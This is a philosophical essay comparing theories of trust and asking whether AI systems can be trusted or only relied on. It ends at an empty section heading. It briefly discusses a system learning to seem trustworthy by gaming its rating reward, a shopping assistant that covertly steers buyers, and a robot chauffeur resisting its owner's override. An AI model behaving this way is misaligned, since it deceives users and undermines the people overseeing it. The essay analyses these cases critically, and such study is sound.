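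The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses two counterexamples to Hawley's account. In one, Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes they are committed to repaying, and he doesn't rely on them to do so, but it seems wrong to say he distrusts them. Hawley's defenders could perhaps answer that distrust involves suspecting a particular person of failing, while the financier need only think that some borrowers will default.

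In Andrew Kirton's example, a sailor's ship had sunk, and the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they obeyed it. He seems to have trusted them to *break* a commitment. One could reply that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But if philosophers can assume an unspoken commitment wherever someone feels betrayed, "commitment" will soon be as vague as "goodwill" was.

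Bennett objects to Hawley's indifference to motives with an example. Charlie agrees to have dinner with a friend on Thursday, forgets, and then agrees to have dinner with David that night. The friend knows that David was inviting her to the same dinner. Charlie will therefore do what she committed herself to do, but only by luck, so her turning up will not show that she is trustworthy. The example counts against the sentence quoted above, but Hawley's later work answers it. According to Kelsall, Hawley's 2019 book says that a trustworthy person intends to keep her commitments, is able to keep them, and avoids making ones she can't keep. Charlie fails the first requirement because she no longer intends to keep her commitment to her friend. That requirement still allows people to keep their commitments for selfish reasons.

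### Responding to someone who is counting on you

Jones arrived at her later view by asking what people need the concept of trustworthiness for. Nickel asked a similar question about trust and concluded that the concept should be broad, whereas Jones concludes that hers should be narrow. A river can't respond to our expectations, so we can control it only by building canals and embankments. But another person can notice that our plans depend on her and treat this as a reason to do her part. Jones thinks we have the concept of trustworthiness to pick out this ability and encourage it, as adults do when they teach children that others are counting on them.

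If we called people trustworthy whenever they were likely enough to do the job, whatever their motive, calling them trustworthy would not explain why they were likely to do it. We would also have no single thing to promote, since fear, habit and vanity call for different methods. This argument is persuasive about raising children but less so about hiring a plumber, when it may be useful to know how likely he is to turn up even if we can't say why.

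Jones defines what she calls basic trustworthiness as follows. B is trustworthy with respect to A, in some domain, if and only if

- B is competent in that domain, and
- B would take the fact that A is counting on her there as a compelling reason to act.

A compelling reason is one that is hard to outweigh, though an emergency may outweigh it. B can act on it out of habit.

Motives play a secondary role in this account. A friend's affection and a teacher's conscientiousness each explain why that person treats "he's counting on me" as a reason. Fear doesn't, because a frightened person carefully tracks what others expect only because it tells her what they might punish. Jones's test is to remove the threat on one occasion and see whether the person still responds.

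She thinks self-interest fails the same test, and uses an example that Hardin took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and a merchant, Trifonov, use army money to make a profit. The arrangement works well until the officer's posting ends, when Trifonov refuses to return the money and denies there was any arrangement.

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit defend a similar theory, in which the trustor has to make the reliance clear and expects that the trustee will treat the "manifest fact" of this reliance as a reason. Kelsall explains that they describe trustworthiness as a capacity that can vary in two ways. It is *dependable* if the person responds in many situations, and *durable* if fear or a bribe would not easily disrupt the response. Kelsall gives the example of a strongman whose strength is dependable, because he can lift heavy weights almost anywhere, but not very durable,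 because he runs away if he sees a mouse.

In an earlier essay, "The Cunning of Trust" (1995), Pettit argued that people may respond to trust because they want others to think well of them. This would help explain why lending a teenager the car can work, since the teenager may drive carefully to deserve the good opinion that the loan expresses. Jones doubts whether such motives produce real trustworthiness, though she discusses Hardin's version of the idea, not Pettit's.

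Trust-responsiveness faces three objections. Baier thought that people often trust others who don't know they are being trusted, and a theory that requires the trustor to make the trust clear can't account for such cases. Jones's definition accounts for them better because it describes what the trustee *would* do. But the trustee must still be able to recognise who is counting on them and for what. People who often fail to notice this, or who keep imagining that others need them, are not trustworthy in Jones's sense.

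Bennett describes a manipulative man who has missed work without a good excuse. He tells a soft-hearted colleague that he could lose his job unless she covers for him, knowing that this will make her feel guilty enough to agree. He has made his dependence clear and expects her to respond to it, but he is exploiting her rather than trusting her. The case is a good objection to defining *trust* by this expectation. It is a weaker objection to Jones's definition of *trustworthiness*, since the colleague may well be trustworthy.

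Bennett also argues that friends want more from each other than a response to their dependence. If a friend comes to dinner only because he knows you depend on his company, you would hardly be satisfied.

### Trust that expects more than morality

Several theories require trustees to have a moral motive. Bennett counts Jones's early theory among these. Carolyn McLeod holds that we trust people to act with moral integrity, that is, to do what they think is right. Nickel argued in 2007 that we trust people to be moved by a moral obligation we believe they have. Bennett objects that people often trust one another without making any such judgment, and sometimes expect more than morality requires.

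Amy Mullin gives the example of a chess player who can trust a regular opponent not to play lazily without having any view of the opponent's integrity. In Bennett's own example, two people organising a conference trust each other to do a *good* job, which includes thinking carefully about how to introduce the speakers and showing real interest in their work. Neither is obliged to do all this, but either might stop trusting a partner who never did more than the minimum.

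Bennett's main case is a friendship that fades. Andrea and Ben are close friends until she spends a year abroad. When she returns, his interests have changed and he no longer finds her jokes funny. He tries to revive the friendship and is honest and kind about his feelings, but eventually they stop seeing each other. Andrea had trusted Ben to go on being her friend, and he has disappointed that trust without doing anything wrong. Keeping up a pretence would have been patronising. Bennett calls this "innocent disappointment", which can hurt as much as betrayal even though nobody is to blame.

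Bennett argues that Andrea planned her life around the friendship lasting, and that people do trust friends to be there in future. One might object that Andrea only *hoped* it would last and trusted Ben only to treat her well while it did, but Bennett's view seems true of close friendships. It also means that the betrayal test, which looks for a failure that lets someone down, may not detect everything that people expect when they trust.

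On Bennett's positive account, when we trust people to do something, we rely on them to do it and expect a commitment of theirs to motivate them. Bennett uses "commitment" differently from Hawley, whose commitments bind people whether they care or not, as a promise does. Bennett calls these normative commitments and distinguishes them from psychological ones, which consist in valuing something and having reasons to act because of it. Ben's commitment to Andrea was psychological, which is why it could disappear. Bennett leaves open whether relying on someone to keep a promise counts as trust, since people often ask for promises from those they do not trust.

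Bennett excludes manipulators by adding that the trustor must share the commitment and believe that the action serves it. A trickster does not share his victim's commitment to her own financial security. Two people can share a commitment for different reasons. For example, one teacher may work hard out of kindness to students and another because she values an educated public. But the requirement works best for friends and close colleagues, whose trust Bennett mainly set out to explain.

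### Trusting someone as a friend

Kelsall tries to explain why motives seem essential to trust in some cases and irrelevant in others. He thinks that whenever A trusts B to do X, the trust depends on a social relationship, so that A trusts B *as* something, such as a friend, a colleague or a stranger. X determines which abilities B needs, and the relationship determines whether B also needs a particular motive.

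Kelsall's first case is a false friend. John tells a personal secret to Charlie, whom he believes to be one of his closest friends, and Charlie promises to keep it. (This Charlie is not Bennett's forgetful diner.) Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. John would be hurt to find this out, even though the secret was safe. Hawley's account seems to imply that Charlie was trustworthy, since he kept his promise. Kelsall replies that John trusted Charlie as a friend, and friends keep each other's secrets out of goodwill.

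Kelsall's second case involves a Christian who has vowed to help a beggar. She feels no goodwill towards him and acts from religious duty. The beggar knows this and can still trust her, because he trusts her as a Christian and not as a friend. Goodwill theories wrongly rule this out. He concludes that Baier described one relationship accurately but mistook it for trust in general.

Critics could say that this brings motives back into a theory that was supposed to do without them. Kelsall answers that skills enter in the same way. Nobody thinks that trust in general requires the ability to keep secrets, but trusting someone with a secret does. The analogy is fair, but Kelsall still needs an independent description of each relationship. Most people would agree that friendship requires goodwill, but they may disagree about what a politician or an employer owes the people who depend on them.

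The proposal also implies that Renfield, who serves the Count in *Dracula* out of fear and a desire for immortality, could be more trustworthy *as a minion* than Van Helsing is as a friend. Kelsall stipulates that nothing could ever weaken Renfield's motives, whereas Van Helsing might conceivably desert his friends in extreme circumstances. Some readers will resist this consequence, but Kelsall accepts it. He thinks, however, that being a trustworthy friend is a finer thing, and that Renfield could never be one to Dracula.

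### The frightened doctor

These accounts give different verdicts on the doctor who treats her patient well only for fear of a lawsuit.

On Baier's account, a patient who knows that his doctor is careful only because she fears being sued can rely on her but cannot trust her. Baier argues in her Tanner lectures that if people do what we trust them to do only because they fear serious consequences if they are caught failing, learning this is reason enough to stop trusting them. On the moral test in *Trust and Antitrust*, a trust relationship is bad to the extent that one side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of the reliance. A doctor who learns that her patients rely on her professional pride may take even more care, but one who learns that they rely on her fear may start protecting herself, for example by ordering tests that would look good in court and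 do nothing for the patient.

Jones's early account also excludes the frightened doctor, since she has neither goodwill nor any wish to respond to the patient's dependence. Jones's later account excludes her only because she lacks that wish. She would take less care with a dying patient who had no relatives, because nobody would ever sue, while a conscientious doctor would take the same care as usual. McGeer and Pettit should also exclude her, because she does not treat the patient's reliance as a reason for what she does. Bennett rules out fear as well, because the patient expects her to be committed to his health and she is committed only to staying out of court.

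Walker and Hawley disagree with Jones. Walker explicitly includes fear of penalties among the motives of trustworthy people. For Hawley, the doctor meets her commitment to give proper care. Both could add that she would not be trustworthy with the dying patient, because there she would fail to do what she ought. All three can therefore criticise her neglect of the dying patient. They disagree only about the man she treats well, and about whether he has any complaint if he discovers her motive.

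On Holton's theory, the patient trusts the doctor, whatever her motives, if he relies on her and is ready to feel betrayed should she neglect him. For Kelsall, whether she is trustworthy depends on what it means to trust someone as a doctor. If the role requires only competent and honest treatment, she is trustworthy in it, but if it also requires concern for patients, she resembles the false friend.

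Kelsall's question seems the right one, even though he doesn't answer it for doctors. A patient who found out about the doctor's fear would probably be uneasy, mainly because he would wonder what she might do when nobody could catch her. Few patients would be as hurt as John was, because few of them thought the doctor was their friend. Hawley and Walker can account for the part of the unease that is about how she would behave in other circumstances. If some unease would remain even after he was sure that she would always treat him well, Baier can explain it and they can't.

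### What each account requires of a trustee

All these accounts assume that the trustee is competent. They differ on what else the trustee needs and whether the trustee has to know that someone is trusting them.

| Account | What the trustee needs besides competence | Must the trustee know? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | At least minimal goodwill towards the trustor | No |
| Jones in 1996 | Goodwill, and a readiness to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them | Yes, when acting on the trust |
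| Holton | To be a person whom the trustor can hold responsible for their actions | No |
| Walker | To do what they ought to do, from almost any motive | No |
| Hawley | A commitment to do the thing in question, and conduct that meets it | No |
| McGeer and Pettit | To treat the trustor's evident reliance as a reason to act | Yes |
| Jones's later account | To recognise when someone is counting on them, and treat it as a compelling reason | Yes, when the time comes to act |
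| Bennett | A commitment that the trustor shares and that motivates the action | They should at least have known, if they are to answer for a failure |
| Kelsall, using Hawley's theory | To keep the commitment from whatever motive the relationship requires, if it requires one | No, unless the relationship requires it |

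## Can an AI system have the motives or commitments that trust requires?

A doctor who acts out of fear still has a motive for treating her patient well, and the patient can blame her if she neglects him. Critics of "trustworthy AI" think that an AI system lacks the motives that trust requires and cannot deserve blame. They conclude that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust one.

### The case against trusting AI

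Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, and Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, defend this conclusion with much the same argument:

1. Trusting involves more than relying. The trustor must also count on the trustee's goodwill, or expect the trustee to do what they ought to do and be ready to blame them if they don't.
2. An AI system has no goodwill towards anyone.
3. An AI system is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
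4. Therefore people can rely on an AI system, but they cannot trust it.

Hatherley illustrates the first premise with a thief who relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine every Monday, and a chronically ill man who trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Hatherley thinks people rely on AI in the way the thief relies on the homeowner, and compares trusting it to trusting the sun to rise. He also quotes Hardin, who would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if its makers had programmed it to discover and serve his interests.

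The two papers differ about why AI lacks goodwill. Hatherley says that AI systems have no motivation at all. Ryan allows that people may program an AI system to have motivational states, but thinks caring also requires conscious feeling, such as satisfaction or suffering. Good evidence that a system pursues goals would therefore count against Hatherley's view but not against Ryan's.

Hatherley imagines an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient, who then dies. People would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, but blaming the software would seem misguided. Ryan adds that trustees must be able to judge when they ought to break a trust, for example when a friend has locked a politician in his basement and asks you to keep quiet about it. He also warns that treating AI as responsible would let companies escape responsibility. That may well be true, and it is a reason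 not to blame AI systems, but it doesn't show that they could never deserve blame.

Ryan borrows a case from Herman Tavani to show that machines cannot betray anyone. A robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to reach a hospital, and it resists his attempt to take over. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no choice. Ryan infers that only full moral agents can betray trust. But if Stout is right that many breaches of trust are not betrayals, Ryan also needs to show that the robot could not let anyone down in this milder sense.

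Hatherley claims that no familiar philosophical account of trust between agents applies to medical AI. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one does, and a single exception would refute Hatherley's claim. Ryan could reply that any account a machine satisfies without goodwill or responsibility describes only reliance. The argument then depends on whether goodwill or responsibility is what distinguishes trust from reliance, which philosophers of trust already dispute.

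### A trustee that responds

Drawing on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al (2023) argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that the function of trust and trustworthiness is to help people overcome their vulnerabilities. This works only if the trustee responds to being trusted. On this account, animals and institutions could respond in this way, but narrow AI systems cannot.

This gives Al an answer to the objection that we trust dogs and banks, so we can trust software too. He can accept that some users sincerely feel trust towards AI, and reply that the feeling won't protect them if nothing responds to it. His argument also implies that a machine might one day respond to trust without being conscious. A bank has no feelings of its own, so if institutions can respond to trust, responding can't require feeling.

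Ryan and Al limit their claims to narrow AI, which Ryan defines as systems that people design and use for specific or limited tasks. His examples include software that detects insurance fraud or predicts tumours, and in 2020 he considered anything more general still speculative. The language-model agents of 2026 don't fit his definition, since the same model may repair a program and advise someone about a divorce.

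Ryan's premises about feeling and blame may still hold for these agents, because a system can handle many tasks without feeling anything. He supports them partly by claiming that any emotional reaction from an AI system is a pre-defined, programmed response. That is no longer accurate, because nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. Al's premise is harder to defend. Software that looks for tumours cannot take account of a patient's reliance on it, but a user can tell a language model that she will take a medicine tonight if it says the dose is safe, and this may change its answer. Whether such a change amounts to treating her reliance as a reason is an open question.

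### Borrowed purposes and minimal agents

Several philosophers had tried to find enough agency in AI systems to make trust possible before these models came into wide use. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, starts from intentionality, the way beliefs and desires are *about* something. John Searle held that only minds have original intentionality, and that a chess program's intentionality derives from the people who build and use it. Chen argues that AI systems have at least this derived intentionality, and adds that a system with sensors and the right history might have rudimentary intentional states of its own.

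Derived intentionality is not enough to make something a trustee, because too many things have it. The words on a shopping list have it, since they are about eggs because somebody wrote them, but nobody trusts the list. Chen's more interesting proposal concerns trust-responsiveness, the disposition to be reliable because someone is counting on you. Chen would build a substitute for Pettit's desire for good opinion into the reward function, the score that a reinforcement-learning system learns to maximise.

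His example is a system that scores applicants for credit. Lenders would rate its decisions much as diners review restaurants, as would third parties such as economists and government agencies, and raters whom others hold in high esteem could count for more. Chen describes this in words, but a simple version would replace the ordinary reward *r* with

*r* + λ(*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ),

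where *e*ᵢ is the rating from the *i*th rater, *w*ᵢ is that rater's weight, and λ sets how much esteem matters overall. Alternatively, the system could infer a suitable reward by observing a trustworthy credit scorer that doesn't use AI.

Chen's list of raters omits borrowers, although a bad decision may hurt them most. A system trained this way would learn to satisfy whoever does the rating. It might also learn to *seem* trustworthy, since that earns good ratings too. Chen recognises that systems can exploit flaws in a reward function, but regards this as a problem for AI research in general. A bigger difficulty is that he defines responding to trust as requiring "a conscious awareness that one is being counted on", which a reward function doesn't supply. Chen has described a way to make a system more reliable for the people who rate it, which could be worth doing, but he hasn't shown that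 the system would be trust-responsive in his own sense.

Durán and Pozzi describe two other attempts. In one, Starke and colleagues (2022) attribute to AI systems a "minimal agency" that doesn't require beliefs or desires. They use Bruno Latour's example of a type of Berlin key that the user can't remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to enforce a rule, they count it as a kind of agent, and they think AI systems also qualify. They then assess a system's reliability, its competence and, in a weak sense, its intentions. On their account, discriminatory results give people less reason to trust the system's intentions. But if a key is an agent, minimal agency can't explain why people trust doctors and merely rely on alarm clocks. Durán and Pozzi similarly doubt that minimal agency is enough to make AI systems responsible for meeting anyone's expectations.

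Lewis and Marsh (2022) take the functionalist view that what matters is how a system functions and how others perceive and reason about it. They regard the refusal to attribute agency to AI as unjustified human exceptionalism, and they connect a machine's ability to betray us with its purpose and the possibility of deception. This connection seems right. Suppose a shopping assistant presents itself as neutral but steers buyers towards brands that pay its owner. A buyer who found out would have a complaint much closer to betrayal than a complaint about a broken light bulb would be. But the complaint seems to be against the owner, who chose the hidden purpose.

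According to Ryan, Mark Coeckelbergh holds that artefacts can support "virtual trust" or "quasi trust" to the extent that they appear to people as social others. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Coeckelbergh may be right about how people experience robots, but a trustee's appearance is poor evidence of trustworthiness. For example, Zholia Alemi appeared to her patients to be a psychiatrist but was not qualified as one.

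### Does a language model have goals?

The debate often fails to distinguish whether an AI system has goals, whether it can care about a person, and whether it can answer for what it does. Something can have one of these traits without having all three. A hungry wolf has goals but doesn't care about the hiker it is following. A toddler cares about her mother but can't answer for breaking a vase. A company can answer for a faulty product even though it has no feelings.

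The best case that language models have goals comes from interpretationism, a theory of mind associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the theory to language agents, including one whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If such an agent then invites guests and chooses a time, the easiest way to predict its next step is to suppose that it wants the party to happen, and for an interpretationist this is enough for the agent to want it.

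*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues from cases in which a language model uses a new name to refer to a new thing. This is hard to explain if the model merely stores other people's sentences, and easier if it has beliefs, desires and intentions. The paper concludes that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have these states. David Chalmers makes a similar conditional claim in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein look at the internal workings of language models and argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of what it takes to represent the world. They treat dispositions to act as a separate matter.

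Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the literature and find no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality or agency. They regard Dennett's approach as useful for predicting behaviour but think it implies nothing about what mental states a system really has. Yet Dennett wrote, in a sentence quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, that anything we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a desire is, and more observations of chatbots won't settle it. Freire and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that people read understanding into even ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. More fluent conversation could strengthen that illusion even if the system doesn't understand any more than ELIZA did.

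Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people (*What Does AI Want?*). In his view, evolved creatures have persistent drives, including a deep impulse to preserve themselves, whereas AI systems have narrow, context-dependent targets and do nothing until somebody asks. The distinction is useful, but trust doesn't obviously require the first kind of goal. A patient needs his doctor to pursue his recovery, whereas her instinct for self-preservation made her afraid of being sued.

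Some evidence should matter even to an interpretationist. When researchers repeatedly ask language models to choose between two outcomes, the models give fairly coherent answers, such as preferring that more lives are saved. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a team including Yujun Zhou tested whether these preferences influence anything else the models do. The team gave seven recent models four kinds of writing task: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. The outcome ranked in either the top or bottom third of that model's preferences, and a panel of three language models judged which entry was better.

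No model reliably wrote better on any task for an outcome it had ranked highly, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 human lives. The models were capable of doing better, because a plain instruction to take maximum care improved the writing on all four tasks. Of the 59 textual features the team tracked, 88.1% moved in the direction the judges favoured with the instruction, compared with 52.5% for the preferred outcomes, which is about what chance would produce.

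The team concludes that researchers should assume language models have no desires until there is evidence to the contrary. The results are strong evidence against treating stated preferences as motives. But the models also wrote worse when winning would fund something terrible, such as weapons aimed at an ethnic group. The team attributes this to training, probably correctly, but people also acquire many of their aversions through training. Anthropic similarly reported, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous (2025), that its Claude models avoided activities that could contribute to real-world harm. An interpretationist could reasonably say that these models have an aversion to some harms but show little sign of desiring the good outcomes they claim to prefer.

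Hardin's account depends on whether a system has goals, specifically interests that include the user's. So do the theories of McGeer and Pettit and of the later Jones, for whom the trustee must treat someone's reliance as a reason to act. The instruction to take maximum care comes close to testing this, because it described the work as extremely important. But it also included an order to try harder, so the improvement may only show that the models follow orders. One reader of the experiment suggested a better test, in which a student asks for help with a subject and explains why passing the class matters. If the model taught better when more depended on its help, without being instructed to, that would be some evidence of the responsiveness Jones describes.

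### Can it care about anyone?

For Baier and the early Jones, a system with goals would still not be a trustee unless it had goodwill. Ryan takes goodwill to require conscious feeling. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, in which about 82% of philosophers rejected, or leaned against, the view that AI systems of the time were conscious. In a more recent survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25% that they would by 2034 and 70% by 2100. There is no generally accepted theory of consciousness, so these figures are educated guesses. They make Ryan's premise that AI lacks conscious feeling reasonable for recent systems but not for AI in general.

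Some of what people want from goodwill, such as the good use of discretion that Baier emphasised, might not require feeling. Suppose a system reliably pursued its user's good in situations its developers had not foreseen, including when nobody was checking. It would deserve a good deal of discretion even if it felt nothing. Baier would probably still class it with Harold's mother and the "well-programmed robot", as dependable but not trustworthy.

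Whether the missing feeling matters depends on what the user wants from the system. *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (Helton 2026) mentions Ayrin, who fell in love with her ChatGPT "boyfriend", and the company Replika, which describes its main product as an "AI best friend". In Kelsall's terms, these users trust a system *as* a friend or partner, and that kind of trust is misplaced if the system doesn't care about them. Someone who uses the same model to check a contract needs it to be accurate but doesn't need it to care about them.

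Even if there were good evidence of kindness, it might be unclear whose kindness it was. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a language model can be viewed as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. The views it sets out about what lies behind the character range from an "outer agent" that uses the character for its own ends to something like a neutral operating system on which the character runs. If there were an outer agent, a user would be in the position of John, whose false friend Charlie kept John's secret for his own reasons. If the system were neutral, there would be no hidden motive, and the user would have to ask whether a simulated character can care about anybody. Dung and Thormann (2026) warn that researchers use the vocabulary of roleplay in different and possibly contradictory ways, so calling a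 model's kindness "roleplay" doesn't establish which situation the user is in.

Bennett's account also depends on caring, but about a shared commitment, not necessarily about the trustor. An AI system could replace one of Bennett's conference organisers only if it valued the conference, and the panda experiment is a reason to doubt that claiming to value it is enough.

### Can it answer for what it does?

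For Walker and Hawley, the question is whether an AI system can have obligations or commitments of its own. Holton's theory raises a related question about responsibility. A user can be ready to feel betrayed by a chatbot, but that feeling is fitting only if the chatbot can be responsible for its actions.

A betrayed friend may demand an explanation and an apology, and a language model can produce both within seconds. But Brophy (2025) points out in *Black Box Deployed* that models often construct such explanations after the decision, and that these may not reflect the process that led to it. A chatbot's apology also commits it to very little. The chatbot has no money to compensate the user and no licence to lose, and its next version may lack the faults it apologised for, or have new ones.

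Good moral judgment doesn't give an AI system the motives or commitments that trust requires. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, the ability to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. They cite studies in which people tended to rate language models' answers to moral questions above human answers. These results are evidence about the quality of the answers, but they don't show whether anyone could fairly blame the model for a bad one. Brophy assumes that language models have no moral agency and proposes ten criteria for judging how they behave in moral situations.

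Courts hold companies liable without asking what the companies feel, so these systems' lack of feelings is not the whole obstacle. A company has assets, a continuing legal identity, and people who can change how it behaves. Lawmakers could conceivably give an AI system some of these things, but Ryan's warning about companies escaping responsibility would be a good reason not to.

Commitments raise a further problem, because people often acquire them by promising. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's sentences could have literal meanings only if the right kinds of intentions lay behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If so, a medical chatbot that displays the words "I will keep this confidential" has not promised anything. The argument about new names, by contrast, starts from the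 fact that models refer to things and infers that they probably have intentions.

The patient doesn't need philosophers to settle this, because even if the chatbot's sentence is meaningful, the company that runs the chatbot, not the chatbot itself, controls who can read the stored conversations. On Hawley's account, the patient can trust the company to keep the conversation private if the company has committed itself to doing so, whatever happens inside the model.

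## Can trust be defined so that machines without motives qualify?

If trust requires a trustee with motives or commitments of its own, the case for trusting AI systems is weak at present. Some philosophers and computer scientists have responded by changing the definition. They agree with most of the tradition that trust is more than reliance, but they look for the extra factor in the user's attitude, the machine's function, the terms on which people use it, or the choices of the people who built it, rather than in the machine's mind.

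To compare their proposals, suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates which patients on its ordinary wards will need intensive care within a day, and nurses watch the patients with high scores more closely. The vendor states that the model flags at least 90% of the patients who later need intensive care. Over a year there are 200 such patients, and the model flags 180. One of the 20 it misses is a man on dialysis, who collapses one night while the nurse is with patients who have higher scores. He survives, but with permanent damage. The hospital then discovers that the developers trained the model on data from very few dialysis patients. Of the patients who needed intensive care that year, the model missed 8 of the 20 on dialysis but only 12 of the 180 who were not.

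### Trusting without questioning

Nguyen (2022) makes the most permissive proposal in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He suggests that trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude is useful because nobody has the time or attention to keep everything under review. Someone who has it is disposed to accept straight away that the thing will do the job, and to resist reopening the question over small doubts, though strong evidence can overcome this resistance. Nguyen borrows this pair of dispositions from Holton's work on resolutions, which people make so that they won't reconsider a plan whenever they feel tempted to.

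A beginner on a climbing wall relies on the rope to save her life and worries about it all the way up, while an experienced climber gives it no thought. Both may know equally well that modern ropes hardly ever break, but only the experienced climber trusts the rope. Nguyen describes losing this kind of trust after a driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could not stop being suspicious of them. The example also separates his view from Ferrario's simple trust, which requires only that people plan to rely on something without checking it further. Trust in Nguyen's sense tends to persist, and a person can lose it without changing any plans.

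Nguyen accepts Baier's betrayal test and thinks that objects can pass it. People say that the ground betrayed them after an earthquake, or that their memories betray them as they age. A memory has no goodwill and has promised nothing, but in Nguyen's view its failure feels like betrayal because it was part of how the person thought and acted. People make outside things part of their thinking and acting in a similar way by not questioning them. Nguyen follows his phone's calendar without question, much as he acts on what he remembers. If something like that fails, he feels alienated from it, as he would from a part of himself that had stopped working. A collapsed bookshelf only annoys him, because he never made it part of his thinking and acting.

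This is a good description of how people live with their tools, but it doesn't show that anyone has grounds for complaint when a tool fails. Nguyen agrees that simple objects are not open to moral criticism. He also presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, not as a replacement for the forms of trust between people.

The nurse trusted the model in Nguyen's sense if she had long since stopped wondering whether low scores were right. In that case, something she had made part of how she worked has failed, and this may shake her badly. The model has not wronged her or the patient, who had no attitude towards it and perhaps never knew that it existed.

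Nguyen's account does support a criticism of the hospital, though. He describes a modern kind of gullibility, in which people too readily make new technology part of their thinking. This is more dangerous with complex systems, because suppliers can change them without users noticing. A hospital that let its nurses stop questioning the scores before anyone had looked at the results for dialysis patients was gullible in this way, and the patient was harmed as a result.

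### Doing what the thing is for

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, begin with trustworthiness instead of trust. They define it as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, so a stronger disposition means greater trustworthiness. How strong the disposition must be, and for which tasks, depends on the context in which someone uses the word "trustworthy". A doctor's patients and the people who run her hospital may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy.

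Machines can have obligations in this sense because they have functions. A heart that beats too irregularly to pump blood isn't working as it should, although it never undertook to do anything. Simion and Kelp distinguish two sources of functions. A *design function* comes from what the designer intended. An *etiological function* comes from something useful that things of this kind did in the past, which helps explain why they still exist. A kitchen knife has the function of cutting on both grounds. If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

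Simion and Kelp need the second source because designs can be bad. Suppose designers build a cancer-detection system that cannot recognise the simplest and most common tumours. It works exactly as they intended, but it is plainly less trustworthy than a system that finds those tumours. Someone who adapted Hawley's account to machines by treating the design as the machine's commitment would have to rate the two systems equally. Simion and Kelp can say that cancer-detection systems exist because they find tumours, so this one does not fully serve its purpose.

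Simion and Kelp also use functions to explain why different systems need different features to be trustworthy. Companies and governments have published long lists of such features, usually without saying what unites them. Simion and Kelp think a feature belongs on a system's list if the system needs it to fulfil its function. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system need not be very explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

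Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that machines can have obligations of this kind but doubts that the account works for most AI systems. YouTube's recommender system survives because it keeps people watching, which sells advertising. If fulfilling its function is enough, the system is highly trustworthy even when it holds viewers' attention with conspiracy videos. Simion and Kelp could avoid this by counting only functions that consist in representing something accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. But that would also exclude AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system whose function is to write useful programs. Carter thinks this would make far too many systems untrustworthy.

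His objection applies to the hospital too. Hospitals may keep buying models like this one because the models find patients who are getting worse, or because they let a ward manage with fewer nurses. If the reason is staffing, a model that saved wages and missed dialysis patients would be fulfilling its function. Simion and Kelp could insist that only benefits to patients count, but the standard would then come from patients' interests, and the appeal to functions would add little.

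Suppose the model's function is to find patients at risk. Missing 8 of 20 dialysis patients shows that it lacks a strong disposition to find them, although a single miss would not, since even an excellent model will miss some patients. If the model's true miss rate for dialysis patients were 10%, and the cases were independent, the chance of so many misses would be about 1 in 2,400. On Simion and Kelp's account, the model is therefore untrustworthy with dialysis patients, although it may be trustworthy with the rest. But the model's obligation to find these patients is of the same kind as a heart's obligation to pump blood, and a heart that fails does not wrong its owner. The man on dialysis can learn from the account that the model malfunctioned, but not who owes him an apology.

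Functions may also help settle whether an updated model is still the system that people had reason to trust. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats retraining as part of what modern AI systems are, so a change in the model's inner workings need not create a new system. He proposes that two systems are the same if and only if they perform the same technical function, are judged by the same trustworthiness criteria, and meet those criteria to compatible degrees. On this account, if the vendor retrained the hospital's model and it began to miss many more patients, the hospital would have a different system. Someone still has to decide how large a drop counts as "compatible".

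### Discretion and the people behind it

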